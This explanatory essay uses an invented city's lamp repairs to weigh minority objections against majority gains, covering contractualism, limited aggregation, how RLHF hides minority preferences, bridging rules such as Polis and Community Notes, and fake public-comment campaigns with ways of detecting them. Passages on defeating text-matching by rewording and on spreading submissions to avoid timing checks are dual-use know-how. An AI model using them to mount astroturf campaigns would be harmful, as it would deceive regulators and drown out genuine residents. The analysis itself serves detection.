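Ursynów's cycle lanes were going to cost at least three times the estimate. The low estimate was probably an honest mistake, because the district had never built cycle lanes and used figures from the city's website. Engineers found out only when they designed the first street that the road safety authorities would also require new crossings, traffic islands and paths to the parking spaces. Someone who had built a cycle lane elsewhere could have told the district this before the vote.

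## How much weight a minority's objection should get

Suppose the invented city tries a new setting for its scheduler. The truck with the lift now helps with ordinary repairs too, so 90 of every 100 residents get slightly quicker visits. The other ten live under tall lamps, and their streets stay dark for weeks. On a common scale of how much this matters to people, each of the 90 gains 1 and each of the ten loses 8. A vote would go 90 to 10 for the new setting, and the total gains exceed the total losses by 90 − 80 = 10. The ten write to object.

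Officials can easily confuse whether these letters are true with how much the city owes the people who wrote them. An inspector can check a single letter about a dark lamp, and her finding holds even if the 90 disagree. But even when everybody accepts the facts, the 90 have interests of their own, and philosophers disagree about how to weigh these against the losses of the ten. In the British liver case, Walmsley's arithmetic was correct, but it didn't settle how much priority a younger patient should get over an older one who would then wait longer.

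### Adding up gains and losses

The simplest way to weigh the interests is to add them up, as utilitarians do. Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* rejects this as a complete answer but explains its appeal. If everyone's well-being has equal value, satisfying N claims of the same strength is N times as important as satisfying one. A city that ignored the ninetieth person's gain would treat it as worthless. Adding also accounts for how much people lose, which a vote does not. If the ten lost 10 each, the total would fall to −10, but the vote would still be 90 to 10.

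The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's best-known case against adding up different people's pleasures and pains, from his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, is about a World Cup match. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in a television station's transmitter room, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means taking the match off the air for 15 minutes, and it has an hour left. With enough viewers, their small pleasures would add up to more than his pain, but Scanlon thought it plainly wrong to make him wait. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quoted the case during that year's tournament and doubted that most people would agree with Scanlon.

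### Comparing complaints one at a time

Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contractualism*). In the 1998 version, people may object only on their own behalf, and each complaint is compared with the others one at a time. A resident under a tall lamp loses 8 under the new setting, while nobody misses out on more than 1 if the city keeps the old one. She can therefore reasonably reject the new setting, and could do so even if she were the only one harmed and a million people gained.

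The best argument for this view is that each resident experiences only their own gain or loss, and nobody experiences the total of +10. The city could tell any of the 90, "You would have gained 1, but somebody else would have lost 8," and expect them to accept that, but it has no comparable reason to give the ten for their loss.

The main objection to considering only single complaints is that numbers sometimes seem to matter a great deal. Suppose the tide is rising around five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock. Each swimmer has the same complaint about being left to drown, so comparing them one at a time produces a tie, and the fairest solution might be to toss a coin. Most people think the lifeguard should save the five. Derek Parfit, who attacked the restriction in *Justifiability to each person* (2003), suggested a harder case. One person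 could suffer agony for a hundred years, or a million people could suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The single person has the strongest complaint, but it's hard to believe that the million should suffer instead.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) accepts much of this criticism. He now calls the strict one-against-one comparison a mistake, because a theory that is meant to take everyone's reasons into account shouldn't ignore most of them. In the new version, the lone swimmer has to consider the reasons of all five others. One person's reason balances her own, and those of the other four make it unreasonable for her to object.

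Weighing unequal harms also requires deciding how many small harms equal a large one, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general way to do this. If eight gains of 1 balanced one loss of 8, the ten residents' losses would cancel 80 of the gains. That would leave ten gains, so the residents could no longer reasonably reject the new setting. However, Scanlon lets reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and he regards relevance as a moral question. The viewers' enjoyment is relevant when the station chooses a time for routine maintenance, but not when Jones is getting shocks. Similarly, the city could properly consider slightly quicker visits when it plans the crews' routes, but perhaps not when it decides whether to leave a street dark.

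### Counting only the claims that are strong enough

Many people want the number of people on each side to matter in some cases but not in others. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls a rule of this kind "Aggregate Relevant Claims". A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker adds up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and ignores the rest.

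Voorhoeve treats a weaker claim as relevant to a stronger one if the person with the weaker claim could permissibly put it first. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their own resources to prevent it, even if those resources could instead have saved a stranger's life. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache. So preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving one life, but preventing headaches cannot, no matter how many.

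The numbers 1 and 8 alone therefore aren't enough to judge the new setting under the rule. If the 90 get a pothole visited an hour sooner, it would be selfish for any one of them to insist on this while a stranger's street stayed dark for weeks. Their gains then don't count, and the city should drop the new setting. If quicker visits keep burst pipes from flooding homes, a resident might reasonably put her own home first. The gains would then count, and their total of 90 would outweigh the total loss of 80. But the rule also gives extra weight to people who are badly off. If the ten had poor lighting to begin with and their losses counted for over 12.5% more, those losses would outweigh the gains.

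In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, 63.9% answered that enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. Another 31.2% thought that neither could outweigh a death, and 4.1% thought that both could. Voorhoeve warns that the sample isn't representative, but the result suggests that the first view appeals to more people than the few philosophers who have defended it in print.

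The most serious difficulty arises when people on the same side have different amounts at stake. In *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), Tomlin supposes that saving ten people from severe impairment outweighs saving one from death, and then adds ten people facing mild impairment to each side. Equal additions shouldn't change the decision. But mild impairment is serious enough to count against severe impairment and not against death, so if each claim is judged against the strongest claim on the other side, only the ten people added to the dying person's side count, which could change the decision to saving that person. The alternative is to judge every claim against the strongest one on either side, and Tomlin argues that this also has results that are hard to accept.

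Joe Horton raises a similar problem for limited aggregation, which he calls a "fatal dilemma". On one branch, the view can favour one side in each of two separate decisions but the other side when the two are combined. An official could then get the result they wanted by choosing whether to put two changes in one package. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* defends the view against Horton.

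The table applies the main rules to the new setting and two variations on it. It treats Scanlon's 1998 view as the one-at-a-time comparison and leaves out any extra weight for people who are badly off.

| Rule | 90 gain 1, 10 lose 8 | 90 gain 1, 10 lose 10 | 9,000 gain 1, 10 lose 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| Adding up | Adopt (+10) | Drop (−10) | Adopt (+8,920) |
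| One complaint at a time | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Limited aggregation, if a gain of 1 is relevant | Adopt | Drop | Adopt |
| Limited aggregation, if it is not | Drop | Drop | Drop |

In these cases limited aggregation always agrees with one of the two older views, and the judgement about relevance determines which. A city can't avoid that judgement by collecting more votes, but it can inform the judgement by reading letters, where people can describe what a loss of 8 is like. Participatory budgeting avoids some of the conflict by giving each group its share of the money, but the city has only one truck with a lift and can't divide it.

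### How learning from choices hides a minority

Often nobody gets as far as weighing the ten people's losses, because the data don't show them. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and a program assigns each answer a score that explains their choices. It typically assumes that people choose option a over option b with probability

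e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u is the score. If the city learned about its settings this way, 90% of the choices would favour the new one, and the program would score it higher by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. It would give exactly the same score if the ten residents lost 80 each instead of 8.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the program. Here the hidden context is whether a resident lives under a tall lamp. They prove that the program ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an option to the alternatives. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

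One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Most users gain a little, but a few never learn how they could have afforded college.

A program that learns from people's choices generally ranks the options by their average benefit if people differ only through random noise that affects every option in the same way. The ranking can go wrong when one group has a lot at stake in one particular option. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, since some people have extreme preferences for bad reasons.

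The people who supply the choices may be unrepresentative as well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that RLHF moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and that the models were less reflective of the opinions of older and religious adults.

#### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each option a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that people disagree for reasons the data don't record. For the new setting, an ideal version of this method would show a 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −8. A cautious developer could judge each option by the bottom 1% of its range, which would be −8 here, and drop the setting.

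The researchers tested this on a set of human choices between chatbot answers. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the program's data didn't show which. The program then compared safe answers with harmful ones that users had obtained through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards. The ordinary method rated the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. One version of the new method did so in 32.1% of cases when it used the average of the range, but in only 13.4% when it used the bottom 1%. It recognised helpful answers with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary method.

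So the range alone didn't help, and the improvement came from being cautious about it. The proof that comparisons don't reveal how much people lose also still applies to this method. And the city couldn't learn from a wide range that people disagree because a street is dark.

### Training for the worst-off group

Another remedy is to judge a system by how well it serves the group it serves worst. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) sorted people's choices into groups with similar preferences, learned a separate reward for each group, and trained the model to raise the lowest of these rewards. They reported that this improved results for minority groups by over 33% compared with ordinary RLHF, without worsening results for majority groups. By this standard, the invented city would keep the old setting, because the lowest reward under the new one is −8.

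Maximising the lowest change in benefit resembles Scanlon's 1998 view but can be much stricter. Suppose another setting would raise the benefit to each of 90 people by 8 and lower it for each of ten others by only 0.1. A program that maximised the lowest change would reject that setting because ten people would lose something. Comparing complaints one at a time, as Scanlon does, would favour it, because missing out on 8 is a far stronger complaint than losing 0.1.

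The groups also have to separate the people who lose from those who gain. If the city divides its residents into two districts, each with 45 people who gain and five who live under tall lamps, both districts gain an average of 0.1 per person, and the city could report that its worst-off group was better off. Lamp height is a missing feature here. Software can look for groups in people's choices, but ten people may be too few to form one. Any of the ten can say in a letter what they have in common.

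*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers an earlier stage, when a developer can ask only some people for feedback. It studies how to divide the questions between groups once the developer has decided whose welfare should have priority. Dividing them well may help a small minority more than a formula for weighting feedback, because training can't protect people whose preferences nobody has collected.

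### Juries

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes software that learns to predict how each person who labelled the training data would judge a new case. The operator specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, and the software repeatedly draws people who fit the description and combines their predicted judgements.

In one study, 18 moderators of online communities chose juries to decide which comments were toxic. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members found in the original data, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed the decision on 14% of comments. Predictions of a juror's rating were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone. The choice of jury therefore affects decisions, but the study can't show that the new decisions were better,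 because people disagree about what counts as toxic.

In the invented city, the result would depend on who sat on the jury. If each juror scored the new setting by their own gain or loss, a jury of 12 with one member from a street with tall lamps would give it an average of +0.25, and a jury with two would give it −0.5. If the city drew juries at random from the 100 residents, about a quarter would include nobody from those streets. Somebody has to decide how many seats the minority gets, which is the original moral question in another form. Gordon and colleagues see it as an advantage that the operator has to make this choice openly, whereas in ordinary training nobody notices it being made.

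### Giving different people different answers

Since about 2024, many researchers have tried to avoid choosing a single winner. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims. A model might present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt whatever perspective a user asks for, or give each answer as often as people in the population would. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a common method of sorting the people who give feedback into groups and learning a separate reward for each group.

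*Hidden Consensus* (2026) gives some idea of how much is lost when an AI system is trained on only the winning answer to each prompt. Twenty people in Malaysia judged which answers to 107 prompts were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer, so training on a single winner would have discarded an answer that most of the judges found acceptable. The study was small, and a majority of three is only two people. It also counted only answers that a majority accepted, so it provides little evidence about answers that only a minority needs.

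Giving people different answers works well when one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else. For example, the college chatbot could ask about family income and mention Pell Grants to people who might qualify. But the lift truck can't be in two places at once, so the city still has to choose between its residents.

Oko and colleagues (2026) defend ordinary RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". But even a perfect utilitarian would adopt the new setting, because the total is +10. If the ten residents have a good moral objection, it is to using the total to decide, and a better estimate of the total won't answer it.

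### Rewarding agreement across groups

A bridging rule gives a high score to statements accepted by groups that usually disagree. It may help the city find a compromise that both the 90 and the ten can accept. Polis, an online platform that informed Taiwan's rules on ridesharing, lets people submit comments and vote on each other's. Its software sorts voters into groups with similar opinions and scores each comment with a formula given in The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*. For each group, the formula adds 1 to the number who agree and 2 to the number who voted, and divides the first sum by the second. It then multiplies the results for all the groups together.

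Suppose the 90 form one group and the ten another, and everyone votes according to their own interest. The new setting scores

91/92 × 1/12 = 0.08.

Now suppose somebody suggests using the lift truck for ordinary repairs on four days a week and keeping it for tall lamps on the fifth. If 70 of the 90 and eight of the ten agree, this compromise scores

71/92 × 9/12 = 0.58.

The compromise has fewer supporters, 78 compared with 90, but a much higher score, as the designers intended. Even one small group can keep a comment's score low by uniting against it.

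The result depends heavily on how the software draws the groups. If it put 45 of the 90 and five of the ten in each of two groups, the new setting would score (46/52)² = 0.78. The compromise would score 0.59 if its supporters were evenly divided, so the ranking would be reversed. (A rule that protects small groups also gives organised campaigns a reason to pose as one.)

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) criticises this reliance on a single division into groups and shows that multiplying the groups' approval rates can reward an uneven split. If one group has 70% of the voters and 60% of all voters approve a comment, the comment scores 0.36 when both groups approve it equally, but 0.43 when everyone in the smaller group and three-sevenths of the larger group approve it. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya,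 scores a comment by its lowest approval rate in any group, which favours the even split.

Blair and colleagues would divide the voters once for each comment, into those who approve it and those who don't. They then score a comment by how well it bridges these divisions on average. In one version, a comment scores well if many pairs of its supporters disagree about other comments. On data from Polis and a French presidential election, missing votes changed their scores much less than those of Polis. Their method would help the city if other comments on its list happened to separate people with tall lamps from the rest.

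#### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a bridging rule to facts. Volunteers write notes correcting or explaining posts, and others rate how helpful the notes are. Wojcik and colleagues (2022), who described the system under its old name in *Birdwatch*, predict the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is a baseline, and iᵤ is how generous the user is in general. The product fᵤfₙ is high when the note suits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint. The system originally showed a note if iₙ reached about 0.40.

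Suppose the baseline is 0.4, all users are equally generous, and viewpoints are either +1 or −1. A note that one side rates 0.9 and the other 0.1 gets an iₙ of only 0.1, because an fₙ of 0.4 explains the difference between the sides. A note that both sides rate 0.9 gets an iₙ of 0.5, so the system shows it. The real program also penalises large values, so its estimates would differ somewhat. It learns users' viewpoints from past ratings, without anyone labelling them as left or right.

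Notes seem to work when people see them. Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that attaching a note to a post cut its later reposts by 46%. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of the 1.76 million notes written on X between January 2021 and March 2025 were never shown. Many of those notes were surely poor or unnecessary, so 90% isn't the system's error rate. Still, a correct note can stay hidden because too few people from the other side rated it helpful.

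### Writing a compromise from people's objections

Polis can give a high score to a compromise only if somebody has written one. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write compromises. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question. One model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule picks a winner, the members criticise it in writing, and the system produces a revised statement in the same way.

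The study involved over 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The successful statements included dissenting views while still respecting the majority's position, according to an analysis of their wording.

This is a better use of objections than counting them. If one of the ten wrote, "You took away the only truck that can reach our lamps," the machine could propose keeping the truck free one day a week. But the voting rule still chooses between the drafts, and a minority in a group of five has more influence on the result than ten people in a hundred would. The machine also doesn't check whether what people write is true, so a false complaint could shape the compromise as much as a correct one.

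Later tests of a related task are less encouraging. DeliberationBank, a 2025 benchmark, tested how well 18 language models summarised what large numbers of people had written about public questions, and the models tended to under-represent minority positions. The city shouldn't assume that a model will include the ten letters about lamps when it summarises a thousand letters about repairs.

### When only one group can see the fault

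Bridging rules are designed to find what people can agree on, which makes them a bad way to find out what is true. Suppose a resident posts the comment, "Crews are closing jobs on tall lamps that are still dark." All ten people on those streets agree. The other 90 have working lamps, and only nine of them believe it. Polis would score the comment at

10/92 × 11/12 = 0.10,

barely above the new setting that the ten opposed. "The city should repair its lamps promptly" would score 0.87 if 86 of the 90 and all of the ten agreed, although it tells the city nothing. If the 90 admitted that they didn't know and left the question blank, the true comment would rise to 0.46, but that is still below the compromise. Community Notes could make the same mistake, since its program may treat agreement within one group as a sign of a shared viewpoint when the group has simply seen more.

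*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Drazen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find informed minorities. People give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. People who knew that the capital is Harrisburg also expected most others to say yes, because they knew the mistake was common. "No" was therefore more popular than predicted, even though it lost the vote. Across 490 questions on various subjects, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting.

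The city could ask all 100 residents whether crews close jobs on lamps that are still dark. Suppose the ten say yes and expect 20% of residents to say yes, while the other 90 say no and expect 4% to say yes. The average prediction is 5.6%, but 10% say yes, so "yes" is surprisingly popular, and the city can find this out without deciding in advance which group knows more.

But a false belief can pass the same test. If ten residents think the lamps contain hidden microphones, and almost nobody else has heard of the idea, their answer will also be more popular than people predicted. The method works best when people who know the truth also understand why others get it wrong, which is likely for state capitals and less certain for rumours. It also can't determine whether ten dark streets are worth 90 quicker visits, because that question has no hidden answer for a minority to know. A surprisingly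 popular answer is a good reason for the city to send an inspector to the tall lamps after dark, even though 90% of residents say nothing is wrong.

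## Detecting false and coordinated objections

Suppose the invented city receives 500 letters in one week about crews closing jobs on tall lamps that are still dark. Ten come from people who live under those lamps. A firm that sells lift trucks arranged the other 490, hoping the city would buy more trucks. The complaint is true, but an engineer who counts all 500 letters will think the fault is 50 times as common as it is. If she discards every letter that resembles part of a campaign, she may discard the ten residents' letters too.

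### Who stands behind a letter

In a coordinated campaign, one party organises a large number of submissions from real or invented people. The firm could have made up names, copied real ones from a marketing list, or asked its customers to send a letter it had written. Some of the ten residents may have asked a chatbot to tidy up their own letters. Counting the submissions does not distinguish between these cases.

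| Letter | Does the person exist? | Did they agree to send it? | Who decided what it says? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an invented person | No | No | The organiser |
| In a real name, without consent | Yes | No | The organiser |
| Supplied text from a willing sender | Yes | Yes | Mostly the organiser |
| Written with AI help | Yes | Yes | The sender |

Consent can be unclear. Someone who taps "I agree" on a canvasser's tablet may think she is signing a petition and later find a whole letter under her name. The categories also matter more for counting people than for learning reasons. The firm's letter adds one supporter of buying trucks if a willing customer sends it, and none if the customer is invented. In either case, the engineer could first learn about the dark lamps from that letter.

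### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*.

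Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced over 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), it hired six marketing companies to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards. Instead, they attached comments to the names of real consumers without their consent. One company took its names from a stolen database posted online. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, so even the party paying for a campaign may not know whether its supporters are real.

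On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules under invented names. Investigators never identified the source of another 1.6 million fakes on that side. That made about 9.3 million fakes for keeping the rules and 8.5 million for repealing them. The remaining four million or so comments were less than a fifth of the total. An official who discarded only the industry's fakes would have made the count less accurate, because the student's would have remained.

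According to internal documents, the organisers of the industry campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The documents don't show that the comments changed the decision. All of this happened five years before ChatGPT's release, with copied text and simple automation.

### Project Jupiter

More recent cases are harder to sort. In October 2026 New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, wrote to the state's environment department about 17,419 comments on an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Residents had complained that their names were on supportive comments after the project's canvassers approached them. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*, describes three patterns in the letter:

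- Between 10,000 and 10,600 comments contained the same supportive form letter. They came from about 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent one comment each, and most gave phone numbers from outside the state.
- About 4,700 comments, mostly against the permit, came from just 17 internet addresses.
- One computer sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations. Several of those officials told Torrez that they hadn't written or authorised them.

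If these groups don't overlap, only 2,100 to 2,700 comments remain. But the flagged comments aren't all fake. Many of the form letters match a list of supporters from the project's website, so a large number of people may have sent them willingly. The 17 addresses sent an average of 276 comments each. A few people with software could have done this, or an environmental group could have submitted its members' comments from its office.

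Torrez wrote that officials can't treat these comments as a measure of public opinion until somebody has verified them, but that the letter doesn't establish who is responsible for any particular comment or what anyone intended. He asked the department to keep its records, mark the comments as unverified and set them aside, and consider reopening the comment period if verification proves impossible. This approach seems right for counting opinions, but a comment that pointed out an error in the emissions calculation would still deserve a reading, regardless of which computer it came from.

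### Ohio's energy comments

Open Road Renewables wanted to build a 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County, Ohio. Its vice president, Doug Herling, read the public comments and found at least 34, all opposing the farm, whose writers had apparently given a false name or falsely claimed to live in the county. Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026) checked the 34 names against voter and phone records and could confirm only one in the stated town. An email to that person bounced. Some real people are missing from such records, but that probably doesn't explain 33 failures out of 34.

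Herling then counted the comments again, leaving out the false, anonymous and duplicate ones. More than 78% of the remaining commenters supported the farm. Support was 58% among those in Morrow County and 44% among those in the three townships where the farm would stand. Herling works for the developer, and leaving out anonymous comments was debatable, since people who disagree with their neighbours have a good reason not to sign. Removing fakes also doesn't settle whose opinions should count, and in this case that determined whether a majority supported the farm.

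Opponents of a big solar farm in Ohio claimed several times in 2025 that residents were ten to one against it. By the end of November, the county and two of the townships had formally opposed the farm, and in December the third township joined them by a vote of two to one. The state's regulatory staff then reversed their recommendation. The ten-to-one claim did not fail under cross-examination until a hearing in January 2026, after all three townships had taken their positions. The state blocked the project in March 2026, according to Kowalski (2026), in *Ohio blocks big solar farm despite apparently fake public comments*.

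Canary Media's *'Falsified' public comments loom over Ohio state parks drilling decisions* describes a similar, earlier dispute in the state, from 2023, in which people had contested about 150 of roughly 1,000 form emails in favour of drilling. More may have been false, because people can only disown emails they know about. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that Ohio's regulators had still done little about the problem by August 2026.

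### One comment that counted as 999,999

People can inflate a comment count without submitting fake comments. Regulations.gov, the website where US federal agencies collect comments, used to ask anyone who attached a file how many people or organisations they represented. The site accepted any number up to 999,999 and added it to the "comments received". In July 2026 Marcum and Haddad tried this on a land management proposal that had 310 comments, and the next day the count was over a million (*No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, 2026).

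The title refers to a rule on federal grants that the White House budget office had proposed. Newspapers had reported half a million comments on it, but Marcum and Haddad suggested that the true number was probably close to the 50,000 or so that the office had already posted. The office eventually posted 164,654, about a third of the newspapers' figure and about three times Marcum and Haddad's.

The operator of Regulations.gov removed the question on September 4, 2026, and rewrote the label on the comment count the following week. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, worked out these dates from archived copies of the site's code. The site still shows the old totals, including 656,575 comments received and 4 posted for a maintenance order covering a single type of aircraft. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that anybody inflated that figure,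 but they can't think of another explanation.

A gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can also have a harmless explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, and the listing for a rule about waterways shows 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted. The two numbers were close for most of the proposed rules in a random sample of 300.

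### Rising volumes since chatbots

Honest people are also writing more. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI, that strains a public service. The researchers used language models to help search 12 countries and considered 2,288 services. They included a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who blamed AI.

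They found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of these, and only outside sources did in the other 26. In 87% of cases, people used language models to write text and then submitted it themselves. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Schmitz and colleagues say that their method can't show that AI caused the surges, partly because demand has many causes and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. They had yearly figures for only 25 cases. But they argue that any other explanation would require officials in many places to have made the same mistake independently. That is reasonable, although officials who all read the same news about AI aren't entirely independent.

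Most of the people in these cases appear to be acting in good faith, and making it easier to complain has led to more complaints before. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. Presumably many of the extra reports were about real potholes that people hadn't bothered to mention previously.

A dispute in Sydney shows how hard it can be to interpret a surge of submissions. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes how a go-kart track that might lose its lease appealed to its fans, who used AI to help write 3,682 submissions to the city council. The previous record was 800. The operator boasted that the 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read. The submissions averaged about 94 words, and at 240 words a minute one person could read them all in 24 hours, so most of the 45 days would have to be spent logging and answering them.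 The fans were apparently real people who liked the track. The city could learn that from the total, but the submissions may have contained only a handful of different reasons.

### Comparing the texts

Coordinated campaigns are easiest to find when their letters use the same words. A program can list every run of five consecutive words in each letter, then divide the number of runs that two letters share by the number that appear in either. A 100-word letter has 96 runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of 101 different runs and score 0.90. But a chatbot can change every fifth word in a second, which alters all the runs and lowers the score to zero.

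Grouping letters by form can still be informative. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* analysed about 51,000 of the comments on the grants rule and attributed about 16% of them to 210 form-letter campaigns. About one in eight opposing comments came from a form letter, compared with nearly nine in ten supporting comments, most of which used the same text. Without form letters, the share opposed would rise from 94% to about 99%. This is good evidence that one organiser generated most of the visible support, but the people who sent the letter may have agreed with it. The 16% is best read as a minimum, because campaigns that give each supporter a different text are much harder to spot.

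To catch reworded copies, software can compare meanings instead of words. It turns each letter into a list of numbers, so that letters with similar meanings get similar lists, and then looks for groups of very similar lists. But independent witnesses to the same fault also write letters with similar meanings, so as the software gets better at recognising paraphrases, it also becomes more likely to group honest witnesses together. For example, "The crew left and my lamp is still dark" and "They closed the job but we have no light" could be one firm's paraphrases or two neighbours' honest reports.

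### Timing and shared accounts

Letters can also share an origin. A thousand submissions that arrive at exact one-second intervals probably come from a program. In New Mexico, the most suspicious link was the single computer behind 22 official names, which text matching would have missed if the comments had been worded differently. Of Torrez's other two patterns, the supportive form letters were detectable by their wording, though they came from thousands of addresses. The opposing comments were detectable because they came from only a few addresses.

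These signals have ordinary explanations too. Everyone in a library or a block of flats may share an internet address. A news report or a neighbourhood meeting about streetlamps may prompt 60 letters by the following morning. A careful organiser, meanwhile, can spread submissions over several weeks and many connections. The method therefore works best against careless campaigns, and it may wrongly flag an honest residents' association that sends all its letters from one laptop.

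### Asking the people named

The city could write to people and ask whether they sent the letters. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned by accident that the constituents named hadn't sent them (Takemura, *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*).

The air quality agency there had proposed rules to reduce sales of gas heaters. A consultant with industry ties hired a company called CiviClick, and the agency received more than 20,000 opposing comments through it. The agency's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Several messages in different people's names came from one CiviClick email address. Another message thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule that his staff had written.

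Staff contacted 172 of the people named, and five replied. Two said they had sent the letters and three knew nothing about them. The agency rightly called the result inconclusive. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of false letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because someone who discovers a letter in their name has more reason to answer than someone who remembers sending it. If people who hadn't sent the letters were three times as likely to reply, the five replies would suggest that a third of the letters were false, not three-fifths. The survey would also miss any letters sent in the names of invented people, who can't reply.

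A better response rate would help a great deal, so the city should probably contact fewer people and try harder to reach each one. It would learn more from telephoning 50 people several times each than from sending 5,000 emails that nearly everyone ignores.

### Scoring letters against one another

Economists have a method called peer prediction for rewarding honest reports that nobody can check directly. In its original form, each person reports a private impression, such as "good" or "bad", and earns more the better that report helps to predict somebody else's. If everyone else is honest, each person does best by being honest too. Using the method requires knowing how different people's impressions are related, which is feasible for simple ratings but used to be impractical for prose.

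Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, use a language model to make the prediction. One of their two methods also takes account of what anyone could have written from a public summary. In the city's case, let x be a resident's letter, y another person's letter about the same repair, and s the city's record of the job. The score could be

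log [ P(y | x, s) / P(y | s) ],

where P is the probability that the model gives to y. If reading "The crew had no lift" makes the neighbour's letter 20 times as probable as the job record alone did, the resident scores log 20, or about 3. "This service is useless" might make it only 1.1 times as probable, for a score of about 0.1. Copying out the job record earns nothing, because the model has already read it.

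Lu and colleagues tested the idea on restaurant reviews and on expert reviews of scientific papers. Scores fell when they removed information from a review. Average scores also fell when they replaced human reviews of papers with reviews by GPT-4, and fell further with GPT-3.5. The drop for AI reviews was larger when they accounted for the paper's abstract. Newer models would probably do better than those two, and a difference in averages doesn't mean that the score could reliably sort individual reviews.

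Peer prediction is a poor defence against a campaign because it assumes that people form their impressions independently. In the example with 500 letters, a letter chosen at random for comparison would come from the firm about 98% of the time. The firm's letters would predict one another very well because one office wrote them all. Residents would score highly only if their letters happened to resemble the firm's, and a resident who was the only witness to a fault would have nobody to match. The method is more promising where the city chooses the reviewers, for example by asking three strangers to inspect the same street.

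### A detector that is right most of the time

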